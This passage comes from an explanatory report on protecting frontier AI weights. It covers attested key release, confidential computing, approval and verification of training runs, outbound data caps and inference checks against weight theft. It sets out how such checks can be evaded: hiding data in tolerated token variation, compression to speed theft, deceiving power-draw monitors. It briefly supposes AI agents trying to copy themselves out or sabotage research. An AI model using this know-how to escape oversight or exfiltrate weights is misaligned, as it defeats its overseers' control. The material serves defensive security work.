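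Siddique tried the release decision on a small example. The service released the key to a machine that reported an approved fingerprint and refused it to one that reported a different one. Both machines were simulated and the key was a placeholder, so the example tested the rules but not the hardware. The 91 checks in the public test suite also don't test the hardware, since they use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on AMD and Intel servers in two companies' clouds.

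Two weaknesses would remain even if all the hardware worked as intended. A fingerprint shows that a machine is running the expected program, but not that the program is safe. If the approved program has a function that exports weights, the attested copy has it too, so someone has to review the code before adding its fingerprint to the manifest. Someone checking a valid signature also can't tell from it whether an attacker has extracted the signing key from a chip. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers readers to published research on physical attacks.

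Siddique sums up the format's purpose as "WCM protects the model from the customer". A developer using it internally would be protecting the model from its own research teams, and would also be the custodian. Two signatures would then add little unless they came from departments with different managers.

### Keeping weights unreadable to the machine's owner

Attested release controls which program gets a key, but the machine's administrator might still read the program's memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent that. The processor runs the job in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment, which the operating system and its administrators cannot read. Weights arrive encrypted, and the hardware decrypts them only inside this area. For a developer with a training interface, this could remove the direct access to weights that server engineers would otherwise keep.

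According to Gekker and colleagues, OpenAI has called for extending trusted computing to AI accelerators, Anthropic has published a joint white paper on confidential inference, and Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. But most current work concerns inference. Gekker and colleagues list confidential fine-tuning and pre-training as work still to be done, although training produces the checkpoints that a vault has to protect.

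Even with confidential computing, weights must be decrypted before a chip can compute with them. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) report in *CloakLM* that the hardware in NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips restricts access to the accelerator's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted. They argue that encrypting this memory would make each read too slow, and the chip reads the weights again for every token. Someone with physical access to the memory might therefore still recover the weights. Thiergart and colleagues want tamper protection for every part of the chip where confidential data is unencrypted, including the cores that do the arithmetic.

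Confidential computing must also cover every machine in a job, since one unprotected machine is enough to expose the weights. Jain and colleagues estimate that it adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20 per cent, though their figure does not cover training, and say that most inference runs without it. They raise these drawbacks while presenting their own software defence, which they intend for use alongside confidential computing.

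Thiergart and colleagues found two further gaps when they compared commercial chips with their draft standard in March 2026. Blackwell relied on a protected area in the host's processor to isolate memory and verify code. Under the draft standard, the accelerator would do both itself, so that a compromised host could not override it. Manufacturers also excluded physical attacks from the threats their products were meant to resist. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, shows that an accelerator can protect its memory without trusting the host's processor, but new hardware features take years to reach the market.

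NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists the newer Rubin generation alongside Hopper and Blackwell as supporting confidential computing. The Vera Rubin platform is in full production, and NVIDIA says its protection extends across a whole rack of machines. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs and 36 host processors, and is the first to offer confidential computing at that scale. This is an advance for large models, whose weights have to be spread over many chips.

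Encrypted connections do not hide the weights from the chips that compute with them, and protecting the host's processor does not remove the need to trust it. A developer worried about attacks by states has to keep attackers away from the hardware with guards and locked racks, unless the manufacturer explicitly promises that the hardware resists physical attack.

### A module that never releases the weights

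Gekker and colleagues propose going further with a secure weight module, a device that would store a model's weights and run the model entirely inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would protect a whole model the way a hardware security module protects a key. Users could send a prompt and get an answer, but the hardware would have no operation that returned the weights in readable form. The experts behind the agenda ranked it eighth in importance among their AI security priorities, four places below confidential computing.

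The argument for the module is that a trusted execution environment depends on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. The module would have no operating system, drivers or general-purpose instructions. It would hold the weights in write-once memory, connected by fixed circuits to a separate area for prompts, intermediate results and answers. An independent monitor would check that the chip was carrying out only permitted operations. Gekker and colleagues think the device might be simple enough for formal verification, which means proving mathematically that the design has certain security properties, and that this is probably impractical for an ordinary GPU.

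Nobody has built one yet, and the engineering problems are large:

- **The enclosure.** Existing hardware security modules contain fairly simple chips. A secure weight module would need a high-performance accelerator in an enclosure that could detect an intrusion and erase the weights. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against states would take 18 months to four years to develop.
- **The answers.** Even if the weights never leave, a thief can collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate it. The module might return less detail, add noise or watch for suspicious patterns of questions. Cryptographers spent decades working out how to use hardware security modules without leaking keys, and there is no comparable body of research for AI models.
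- **Speed.** Gekker and colleagues suggest a slowdown of less than 10 per cent as a target. They expect the main difficulty to be designing a fast enough inference chip, not the security features.
- **Updates and keys.** The developer must be able to fix the module's built-in software, but each fix changes the fingerprint that attestation checks. Someone also has to generate and hold the keys, a role that falls to the chip manufacturer in today's trusted execution environments.
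- **Repairs.** Engineers would have to diagnose faults without looking inside, perhaps from signed error reports that reveal nothing about the weights.

Gekker and colleagues expect the complete module to be several years from production. Even then, it would be of limited use to a developer's own researchers. Training changes the weights at every step, which write-once memory does not allow, and a device that returns only answers would not help much with interpretability research. The module would suit a finished model that people only need to run, but checkpoints in training would still need a vault and ordinary accelerators.

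### When keys disappear and copies turn up

If the module holding the master key fails and three of the five shares are missing, the company can no longer read any of its checkpoints, even if every file is intact. A saboteur could therefore do as much damage by destroying a few kilobytes of keys as by destroying 904 TB of data. The company should keep identical modules in more than one building, and require as much approval to destroy a key as to release one. It should also practise recovering the master key, because the people holding shares change jobs, and a missing or damaged share may otherwise go unnoticed until it is needed.

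Expiring permissions can also cause a temporary loss of access. If the service that renews them goes down, every job that depends on it will stop, and interrupting a large training run could leave thousands of accelerators idle. Longer-lasting permissions would reduce that risk but give an intruder more time to use a key. A backup service in another building is better, provided it follows the same rules and writes to the same log.

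Forgotten copies are more dangerous because encrypting the official checkpoint does not encrypt them. Some will be older than the vault, and others appear during normal work when engineers convert weights to faster formats, programs save the contents of memory as they crash, or training machines keep local copies to save time. At four bits per weight, a quantised copy of a 2 TB model takes up 0.5 TB. Searching for a checkpoint's fingerprint will find exact duplicates but miss converted or quantised copies, whose fingerprints differ.

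The log of key releases is a better place for the company to start. Readable copies made since the vault opened should exist only on machines that received a key, or on machines that those could send files to, so staff can check and wipe these machines one by one. The inventory should also include portable drives. The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues requires encrypted physical media for any transfer between weight enclaves that exceeds the limit on outgoing data, and each drive used this way holds another copy of the weights.

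Backup software can undo much of this protection. A backup of encrypted checkpoints is useful and fairly safe if it contains no readable keys. But if a general backup system copies a training machine during a job, it may capture readable weights and keep them for years under the retention rules for ordinary office files. The company can avoid this by excluding every machine that handles weights from its general backups and having the vault make its own backups.

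## Approving a training run and proving which run took place

The vault can check that a machine is running an approved program, but people have to decide which programs to approve. A training program is harder to judge than one that only runs a model, because the same code can improve the model or plant a backdoor in it, depending on the data. After training, the company also needs evidence that the new checkpoint came from the run it approved.

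### One job from request to result

Suppose a researcher thinks that a covered model would make fewer mistakes in mathematics after fine-tuning on 50,000 corrected proofs. With direct access, the researcher could start the job in minutes and tell nobody. Thiergart and colleagues require testing, signing, attestation and dual authorisation in their draft standard for SL5, but they leave the sequence to each company. A company could arrange it like this:

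1. The researcher writes a statement of purpose, which names the starting checkpoint, the data, the training method, the computing budget and the measurements the researcher wants back. The researcher's manager decides whether the job is worth running. Software can reject an incomplete form.
2. An engineer from another team reviews the code and decides whether it does what the statement describes. Data from outside the company waits in a separate staging area while software screens it for poisoned examples, and people examine whatever the software flags. An AI reviewer can help with both tasks but should not have the final word.
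3. A test system runs the code on a small, harmless model and compares the files it writes and the memory it uses with the request. Software can pass or fail the job.
4. Two authorised people, at least one of them a custodian, give the final approval. A signing service then signs a single fingerprint of the code, data, settings and starting checkpoint. If anyone changes one of these later, the fingerprint no longer matches and the approval lapses.
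5. The machines in the enclave attest to their identity and software. The vault checks the evidence automatically, and nobody can overrule a failure.
6. The vault releases the key for that one checkpoint and for the expected length of the job. This is automatic too.
7. The job runs with nobody logged in. Software records its progress and stops it if it exceeds its budget. An engineer on duty can stop it but not change it.
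8. The vault encrypts the new checkpoint under its own key and records which checkpoint and which approval it came from. The new checkpoint automatically gets the same protection as the old one, and only the custodians can lower it.
9. Software sends the researcher the measurements listed in the request, such as the loss and the scores on a set of test problems. A person decides on any request for more.

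Software can handle every step that only compares one thing with another. A reviewer has to judge whether a job should run, and this is the step where a harmful job is most likely to get through. The statement of purpose helps by giving the reviewer something to compare the job with. If the stated purpose is about proofs but a tenth of the data is about something else, the reviewer can ask why.

Reviewers could not give every job this much attention. At a hypothetical company where 200 researchers each submitted five jobs a day, half-hour reviews would require more than 60 full-time reviewers. But most jobs repeat a known method with new data or settings, so the company would want a small library of approved training programs. If nine in ten jobs used one of these programs, and software checked the rest of each request against fixed limits, six or seven reviewers could handle the remaining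 jobs.

### Weight enclaves and the network around them

Thiergart and colleagues divide a developer's computers into two zones. The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, though it may link several of the company's own sites. The weight enclaves are inside this network and hold the covered models. Everything that needs direct access to the weights happens in an enclave, including training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research. An enclave can receive code and answer requests from the surrounding network, but it runs only software that the company has tested and signed.

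The draft also bans interactive coding environments from the enclaves. In these environments, a researcher runs a command, looks at the result and then decides what to run next. Much AI research is done this way, but it leaves no time for anyone else to review a command before it runs.

The rules are looser in the rest of the SL5 network. People and AI agents can run code there that has not been through full human review, as long as it stays on confined machines with few privileges. Lower-risk models can also run there. A researcher might try twenty versions of an idea on a small model in an afternoon, then submit the best one to be signed and run on the covered model.

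The main reason to have two zones is that AI agents may soon do much of the research. At a company close to full automation, a covered model would design experiments and write their code. The model has to run in an enclave because running it requires its weights, but most of its experiments don't need those weights and can run outside. Agents write code much faster than people can read it, so if every line needed a human reviewer, research would slow to the reviewers' pace, or the reviewers would start approving code they hadn't read.

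The division also protects against the agents themselves. A model trying to copy itself out or sabotage research could write harmful code, but could not run it beside its own weights unless someone signed it. Thiergart and colleagues say their defences against states largely overlap with those needed against such models, and that this version has no measures designed specifically for them. They also warn that outside data may contain material meant to mislead AI systems that review code. That risk is a good reason to keep a person in charge of approvals for the enclave, even if AI reviewers find more faults than people do.

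Training runs on the covered model, which most need watching, would still need approval, and a queue could form. Researchers would keep wanting to test ideas on that model because results on a small model do not always hold for a large one. If a company shortened the queue by signing whatever the agents produced, it would still bear the costs of running the enclave but get little protection from it.

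These rules may come too late for the situation that inspired them. According to SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, AI research will probably be automated before SL5 is achieved if current trends continue. The March 2026 draft is version 0.1, and work on the next version is one of the projects described in *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS.

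### Crashes, urgent fixes and training at several sites

When a training run crashes, an engineer normally logs in to the machine and looks through its memory. In an enclave nobody can log in, and the memory contains weights. The draft standard gives no procedure for this case, so a company would have to write its own. In advance, it could sign a diagnostic program that reports where the job stopped, the sizes of the matrices involved and whether any number grew too large to store, without revealing any weights. The engineer could then try to reproduce the fault outside the enclave, using random weights in matrices of the same size.

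Many crashes come from failed hardware, and the job only needs to restart from its last checkpoint. If the fingerprint of the code, data and settings is unchanged, the original approval should still cover the restart, and software can do it automatically. The hardest faults to find appear only at full scale or with the real weights. Engineers may have to write, test and sign a separate diagnostic program for each question they have about such a fault, so work that takes an hour with direct access could take days.

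If 10,000 accelerators cost $2 an hour each, a delay that stalls a run wastes $480,000 a day. The US standards agency NIST, whose security controls Thiergart and colleagues build on, advises organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation where public safety requires an immediate response, but it doesn't suggest an alternative. A sensible rule is to let one person stop a run at any time, since stopping it exposes nothing, but to require the usual two approvals for a change. The company can make urgent changes faster by keeping reviewers on call and by approving a range of settings in advance, so that an engineer can lower the step size without a new signature. Intruders and impatient researchers would soon favour an emergency route with weaker checks.

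Operations that are harmless individually can do harm in combination, so reviewers should approve a job's whole sequence of operations, not just each operation.

Training across several sites is difficult under the draft standard because each enclave must fit in one building and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the outbound cap has to go by encrypted drive. When two sites train one model together in the usual way, they combine their gradients at every update, and the gradients for a trillion weights are about 2 TB. Couriers cannot carry that much every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues accept that such training may be infeasible. They speculate that separate sites might do reinforcement learning and combine their results once a day by courier.

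This restriction would be a significant burden on developers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centres. A company following the draft would have to fit its largest runs into one building or change how it trains. The restriction would matter less if encrypted long-distance links could withstand a state's attack, but Thiergart and colleagues list whether they could as an open question.

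### Recording a run so that an inspector can check it

An inspector, from the company's audit team or from outside, has a finished checkpoint and a signed request for a training run, and must determine whether that run produced the checkpoint. Repeating the whole run to check is impractical. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) gives two reasons: it would take as much computing as the original, and the developer would probably refuse to hand over the data, settings and weights.

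Two honest runs can also end with different weights, either because they start from different random numbers or because small rounding differences between chips add up over a long run. But if a machine starts from the same checkpoint and processes the same batches of data in the same order, it should arrive at almost the same weights after a few updates.

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) already used this idea. In its scheme, the developer records hashes, which are the short fingerprints described earlier, and the inspector later chooses which batches to check. Applied to a weight enclave, the procedure has four parts:

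1. Software divides the run into short segments. At the end of each one it hashes the checkpoint and the data used, and writes the hashes to a log that nobody can edit.
2. When the run is over and the log is complete, the inspector picks segments at random.
3. For each one, the vault supplies the starting checkpoint and the data to a machine in the enclave. The machine confirms that they match the logged hashes and runs the segment again.
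4. The machine compares its result with the recorded end of the segment and reports a match or a mismatch. The inspector never has to see the weights.

The inspector should also confirm that every segment starts from the weights the previous one ended with, and that the last segment ends with the checkpoint in the vault. Otherwise the log might describe a genuine run that produced some other model. This check only requires comparing hashes, so the inspector can do it for every segment. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) adds a way for the developer to commit to its random numbers before training, so it can't choose convenient ones afterwards.

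The number of segments to check depends on how small a share of altered segments the inspector wants to be able to detect. Suppose someone altered 1 per cent of the segments and re-running an altered segment always reveals it. A single random check has a 99 per cent chance of landing on an unaltered segment. The chance that 300 checks all do so is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the inspector has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered segment. In general, if a share s of the segments is altered, k random checks have at least a 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ chance of finding one.

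For a run of 10,000 segments, the results are:

| Altered segments | Chance that 300 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | Almost certain | 29 |
| 100 (1%) | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 (0.01%) | 3% | 9,500 |

Three hundred checks repeat only 3 per cent of this run, and a run ten times as long would need hardly any more. Random checks can therefore show, with little extra computation, that most of a run was done honestly, but they are likely to miss a single bad segment, which might be enough to plant a backdoor. To guard against that, a company has to rely on the data review before the run and on tests of the finished model.

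Storage may cost more than computing. Re-running a segment requires a complete checkpoint from its start, and 10,000 checkpoints at 14 TB each take up 140,000 TB. The researcher's proof-correction job needs only 14 GB per checkpoint, or 140 TB in total, because it trains an adapter with a billion numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a full-weight run, the company could choose which segments to keep during the run. After software logs a segment's hashes, a random draw would give its files a 3 per cent chance of being kept, and the company would otherwise delete them. The draws must be independent and unpredictable so that nobody can tell in advance which segments the inspector will check.

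### How well the checks work

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tried this kind of checking on three small neural networks. They trained honest models and simulated three kinds of cheating: poisoned data, corrupted gradients, and runs in which the trainer skipped some of the work and made up the record. They re-ran ten random segments of 50 updates from each run. They also compared statistics from the run, such as gradient size, with those from a training run of their own.

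Re-running segments caught every model trained with poisoned data or corrupted gradients, because that cheating affected every segment. Runs with skipped work were harder to catch. When a tenth of the run was missing, ten checks missed between 31 and 47 per cent of cases, roughly in line with the 35 per cent expected from the formula. When half was missing, they caught every case. The statistics added little and could not distinguish runs with skipped work from honest ones. A made-up record can look entirely normal to an inspector who sees only a company's graphs and logs.

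The experiment also casts doubt on whether re-running always reveals an alteration. Because chips round numbers differently, the inspector has to accept small mismatches. Nguyen and colleagues set the limit on these mismatches by re-running segments of their own training. For one type of network, the limit ranged from 5 to 84 per cent of the distance the weights moved during a segment. At the upper end, a segment could pass even if its final weights were off by most of that distance. The largest model they tested had about 500,000 parameters, and they did not test cheating methods designed to go undetected by re-running. Chips and software that give exactly repeatable results would help a developer more than extra checks would.

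Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a similar approach in *Training Witnesses* on language models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters. A small program makes a signed entry for every update, hashing the data and recording compressed summaries of the weights before and after. These summaries link each update to the next. The program then replays about 1 per cent of the updates to check that they followed the declared method. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the system increased running time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. It almost always detected undeclared data when there was enough to poison the model meaningfully. It can also show whether a particular document was in the training data.

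Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or alter the program that signs the entries. In ordinary use, this depends on disguising the program's code, but a capable state might be able to decipher it. A weight enclave could instead run the program on attested hardware. The models are still about 500 times smaller than a trillion-parameter one, and 19 per cent is a lot to add to the cost of a very large run, though a developer could afford it more easily for fine-tuning.

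With a zero-knowledge proof, an inspector would not need to trust the developer's hardware. Such a proof shows mathematically that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves that a run used only permitted data and followed its declared settings. The inspector sees a few hashes and budgets but none of the training examples. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes adapters as the natural place to start, because only a small part of the model changes.

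The obstacle to proving large training runs this way is speed. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second to prove one update of a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion to size, proving one update of a trillion-parameter model could take more than a day. For now, re-running random segments of training is more practical for large models.

### A run that nobody declared

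The checks described so far cover only runs that someone has declared. An inspector could verify all 10,000 segments of the proof-correction job and still not know whether another job was running on nearby machines.

The vault's log of key releases is the best evidence for detecting secret training of an existing covered model. Each release should match an approved job, and each job should end with a new checkpoint in the vault or a recorded failure. If a key was out for ten hours but the job took six, the difference needs an explanation. The log will not show a run that used a forgotten copy of the weights or trained a new model from scratch, so the inspector has to account for the chips to find those runs.

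Scher and Thiergart describe how a data centre could show that it had not carried out a forbidden training run. It would list everything its chips had done and let an inspector verify enough of the list that the remaining chip-hours were too few for such a run. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips and an inspector verifies 97 per cent of a month's use. The other 3 per cent is 216,000 chip-hours, or 300 chips running all month. That is far too little to train a leading model from scratch, but ample for fine-tuning one. The method therefore suits agreements about very large training runs better than a company's search for small unapproved ones.

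Electrical measurements can show whether the list is plausible. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measured the current drawn by a GPU and trained a detector on idle time and inference alone. The detector caught all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. A serious weakness is that if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording normal use, the detector can miss later training and give no sign of a problem.

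This could be useful on machines that should only run finished models. It would help less in an enclave where training is allowed, because Kimpson's experiment did not test whether one training job can be told from another. False alarms could also be a burden. If each of 10,000 GPUs raised one every 8.8 hours, the company would have to investigate more than 1,000 an hour.

Results against known disguises may also be too encouraging. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power reading could fail to rule out if the operator did everything possible to deceive the inspector. In the worst case it was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, so the reading ruled out almost nothing. The figure fell to about 6 per cent when the inspector could also re-run the declared work under the strictest conditions studied,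 so power readings are more useful alongside re-running than as a substitute for it.

An inspector could also record the network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that its declared jobs account for all of that traffic. The device is still an outline design. A weight enclave would be a good place to try one because it has few connections to monitor.

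### Who could give approval

A company can approve or reject each job because it already has the code and data. An outside body would have to request them, and what it needed would depend on what it was approving.

| Who approves | What they would decide | What they would need to see | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Whether each job may run | The purpose, code, data and test results | Reviewers work for people who want the job to go ahead |
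| A regulator | Whether the company may run certain jobs, or a certain amount of training | The approval procedure, the logs and the full files for some jobs | Finding enough skilled staff to keep up |
| A treaty body | Whether a country's training follows the agreement | The training plan, proof that declared runs took place, and an account of the country's AI chips | Countries do not trust one another with their code |

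Regulators do not approve individual runs today. From 1 January 2027, an Illinois law will require large developers to protect weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access (Nee, *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*). A company could use the procedure above as evidence that it complies. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, goes further. Under it, the government would set hazard levels for models and the safeguards for each level, and independent examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do in banks.

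Scher and Thiergart describe two ways a regulator could control training through the chips. It could approve every job, or it could license each chip for a set time or amount of computing and renew the licence if the company's records matched what the chip had done. Approving every job gives the regulator more control, but at a company with 1,000 jobs a day it would cause long delays or become a formality. Licences make more sense for routine work, with individual approval only for the largest or riskiest runs. Both methods need secure hardware that they thought would take years to develop.

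A treaty body would have the hardest job, because a government might be helping the developer to cheat. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the body could approve a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer would submit its plans for the model's architecture, training data, tests and intended uses. Inspectors would then confirm that the training followed these plans by re-running parts of it in a data centre that all sides trusted to keep information confidential. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that software could review the code and methods, so that no foreign official would have to read them.

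No data centre of this kind exists, and building one that rival powers trusted might require new chips or extremely strict security. Scher and Thiergart think that in an emergency, physical access could make up for immature technology. Inspectors could read the code inside the data centre. Interviews with staff and reports from whistleblowers might also reveal a secret run that no instrument had detected. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using several complete sets of checks at once, so that the agreement does not depend on any one of them.

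Outside approval also increases the number of people and machines that handle a developer's secrets. An inspector who can read the training code becomes a target for bribery, and a shared data centre that re-runs training segments must hold checkpoints. If a regulator trusted the hardware in the developer's enclave, it could avoid most of this risk by running its own signed checking program there and taking away only the results. A foreign government would have much less reason to trust that hardware.

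## Limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold weights

Reviewers will sometimes approve harmful code, and an inspector may not find out until long after the run. A physical cap on outbound data gives the company more time to notice. The weights take up terabytes, while most of what people need from a model, such as answers, test scores and error messages, is small. A limit that barely affects this traffic can therefore make it take months or years to copy the weights out, even if nobody has detected the theft.

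### How long a copy would take

The time needed to send a file is its size divided by the permitted rate:

t = S / r

A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per weight takes up 1 TB. Copying it out over a link that carries 1 GB per second would take about 17 minutes. A cap of 1 MB per second would raise that to about 12 days, and a cap of 10 kB per second to about 3.2 years. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that compression makes theft much faster, so a developer should base its cap on the compressed size of the weights. If a thief could shrink the 1 TB file tenfold, copying it out at 10 kB per second would take about 116 days.

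| What leaves | Size | At 1 MB per second | At 100 kB per second | At 10 kB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete checkpoint, with resumption data | 14 TB | 162 days | 4.4 years | 44 years |
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 TB | 23 days | 231 days | 6.3 years |
| Weights at one byte each | 1 TB | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| The 1 TB file shrunk tenfold | 0.1 TB | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |

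A slower theft is also easier to catch. Suppose the company has a 1 per cent chance (another invented figure) of noticing an intruder on any given day. It would catch a 12-day theft about 11 per cent of the time and a 116-day theft about 69 per cent of the time. A thief would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of going unnoticed for 3.2 years. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, add that a model may no longer be worth stealing by the end of a leak that takes months or years.

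The limit has to be in hardware that the machines behind it cannot reconfigure, because an intruder who controlled those machines could switch off a limit set in their software. It also has to cover all the data leaving the site, because separate allowances for each of 10,000 servers would add up to a very large total.

A cap on outbound data does not protect small secrets. At 10 kB per second, a 32-byte encryption key takes about three milliseconds to send, and a training method that fits in a few lines of code takes little longer. The vault's keys therefore need to stay inside hardware security modules no matter how tight the cap is.

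### Keeping useful output under the limit

In their draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues require a hardware cap on all data leaving a weight enclave. They treat the cap as the defence that should still hold if monitoring fails or someone gets around the other controls. Their approach requires the covered model to be much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary. If it isn't, the developer needs other controls. The draft gives no figure for the cap, which each organisation must base on the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

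Even internal use can make a low cap hard to keep. If a developer runs 1,000 AI research agents in the enclave, each producing 50 tokens a second at about two bytes per token, they would send out 100 kB per second. At that rate, the compressed file in the table could leave in 12 days. If nine-tenths of the tokens are intermediate reasoning that nobody outside needs, removing them from the output would let the developer lower the cap to 10 kB per second, and the file would take 116 days to leave.

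Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing reasoning in this way, along with several other methods of reducing outbound data:

- Put systems that need a lot of data from the model inside the enclave, so that their traffic never crosses the boundary.
- Combine results before sending them, or extract only the part that someone needs.
- Have the covered model send out a short plan for an experiment, and let less capable models outside write the code and run it.

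Discarding a model's reasoning can make it harder for staff to work out why the model did something harmful. The company could keep the full text in the enclave and run its monitoring software there.

A low cap also conflicts with the kind of training interface that Thinking Machines sells. If one round of reinforcement learning produces a million tokens, the server has to return 2 MB of tokens and 4 MB of log-probabilities. This takes six seconds at 1 MB per second but ten minutes at 10 kB per second, and a training run may have thousands of rounds. Under the lower cap, the program that scores the answers and any custom loss function would have to run inside the enclave. Researchers would then need someone to review and sign code that they could otherwise keep on their own machines and change at will.

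Some transfers are too large for any useful cap. Sending a complete 14 TB checkpoint to a backup site at 10 kB per second would take 44 years, so under the draft standard it would have to go by encrypted drive. Because a drive can carry the whole checkpoint past the cap in an afternoon, the company should control its removal from the enclave as strictly as the release of a key, with two people's approval, and send the drive's encryption key by a separate route.

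The cap applies only to outbound data, so code and training data can still enter quickly. Thiergart and colleagues also want organisations to account for the bandwidth they use, look for unusual traffic and monitor for hidden data. The NIST control they build on calls for regular tests of whether data can leak out. A company could run such a test with a model-sized file of random numbers, which would do no harm if it leaked.

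### When the model serves the public

A service that sends its customers 1 trillion tokens a day, at about two bytes each, sends out 2 TB a day, or 23 MB per second. A cap on outgoing data can't be lower than that without cutting customers off, and at that rate a 1 TB file could leave in about 12 hours. The service does not meet the draft standard's condition, because its daily output is as large as the model's weights.

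A cap therefore suits a model that a company uses only internally much better than one it sells. It can still help with a public model by removing spare capacity, so that a thief would have to use bandwidth that customers need. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend that inference servers send messages only in answer to incoming requests. Stolen data could then leave only inside what looked like an ordinary answer. Their main proposal, inference verification, addresses that possibility.

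### Recomputing a sample of the answers

A server picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Running the same model again with the same prompt and seed should produce almost exactly the same tokens. A server that hid data in its answers would have to change some of the tokens, and rerunning the model can reveal those changes.

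The scheme has four steps:

1. The system that passes messages between customers and the model logs every prompt, answer and seed, along with the version of the model.
2. A separate, trusted verification server draws answers from the log at random and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
3. It scores each token by how likely an honest computation was to produce it, and flags those with very low scores.
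4. The security team investigates large discrepancies. It can slow down the accounts involved or take a machine out of service.

Checking an answer is typically three to ten times faster than writing it, because a model has to write one token at a time but can process a finished text all at once. The company also needs to check very few answers. If 1 per cent of answers carry hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and 12,460 checks have the same chance of including at least 100. A service that sends 1 TB a day in answers of two kilobytes each sends 500 million answers, so 12,460 checks would cover less than 0.003 per cent of them. A thief who hid data in only one answer in a million would probably escape such a small sample, but could take at most 1 MB a day and would need more than 2,700 years to steal a 1 TB file.

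Even uncompromised servers don't always reproduce their answers exactly, because of the same rounding differences that make repeated training runs drift apart. When two tokens are almost tied, these differences can change which one the server picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 per cent of the points in the resulting texts, every run that had reached that point continued with the same token. The check has to tolerate the variation at the remaining points, and a thief could hide data in it.

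If the check would accept any of n tokens at some position, a thief can hide at most log₂ n bits there. With one acceptable token, the position carries no data. With two it carries up to one bit, and with a free choice from a vocabulary of about 65,000 it carries up to 16 bits, or two bytes. Adding up the limits for all positions gives the most data a thief could send without failing the check, whatever the method.

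Rinberg and colleagues measured this on four open-weight models, using 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. Their score alone rated about 0.1 per cent of honest tokens in one model as maximally suspicious, so they added a second test that checked whether the token was among the model's likeliest choices before the random number was applied. A token that fails only the first test counts as "suspicious", and one that fails both counts as "dangerous". On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, the checks cut the capacity available to a thief to less than 0.5 per cent of the original. At about a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a 1 TB model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one.

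That is a large improvement, and the real leak would probably be smaller, since 0.5 per cent is a worst case. But the busier service described above sends 2 TB a day, and 0.5 per cent of that is 10 GB. At that rate, a 1 TB file could leave in 100 days, or in 10 days if it were first shrunk to a tenth of its size, so a company would still have to detect the theft quickly.

The paper's abstract puts the false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1 in 100, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, or 1 in 10,000. The rate applies to each token, so the difference matters. If errors were independent, an honest 500-token answer would have about a 5 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at 1 in 10,000, and a 99 per cent chance at 1 in 100. Even at the lower rate, checking a trillion tokens would produce 100 million false alarms.

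The scheme also requires that the log be complete and impossible to alter unnoticed, and that nobody can influence the seeds or predict which answers the verification server will draw. Rinberg and colleagues assume that no data escapes in other ways, such as through the timing of messages. The verification server needs a copy of the weights, so it must be protected too. It only has to send out verdicts, so its outbound cap can be extremely low.

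Many companies speed up their services by having a small model draft tokens for the large one to accept or reject. The experiments did not cover this method, and some versions of it would let more hidden data through. Verification also does not stop a customer from copying a model's abilities by training another model on its genuine answers.

### Telling tampering from rounding errors

Rinberg and colleagues let each company decide how many flagged tokens should trigger an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. Within 250 responses, the rule raised an alarm on nearly every stream of honest traffic. It also missed every attack by a server that did not know the seeds.

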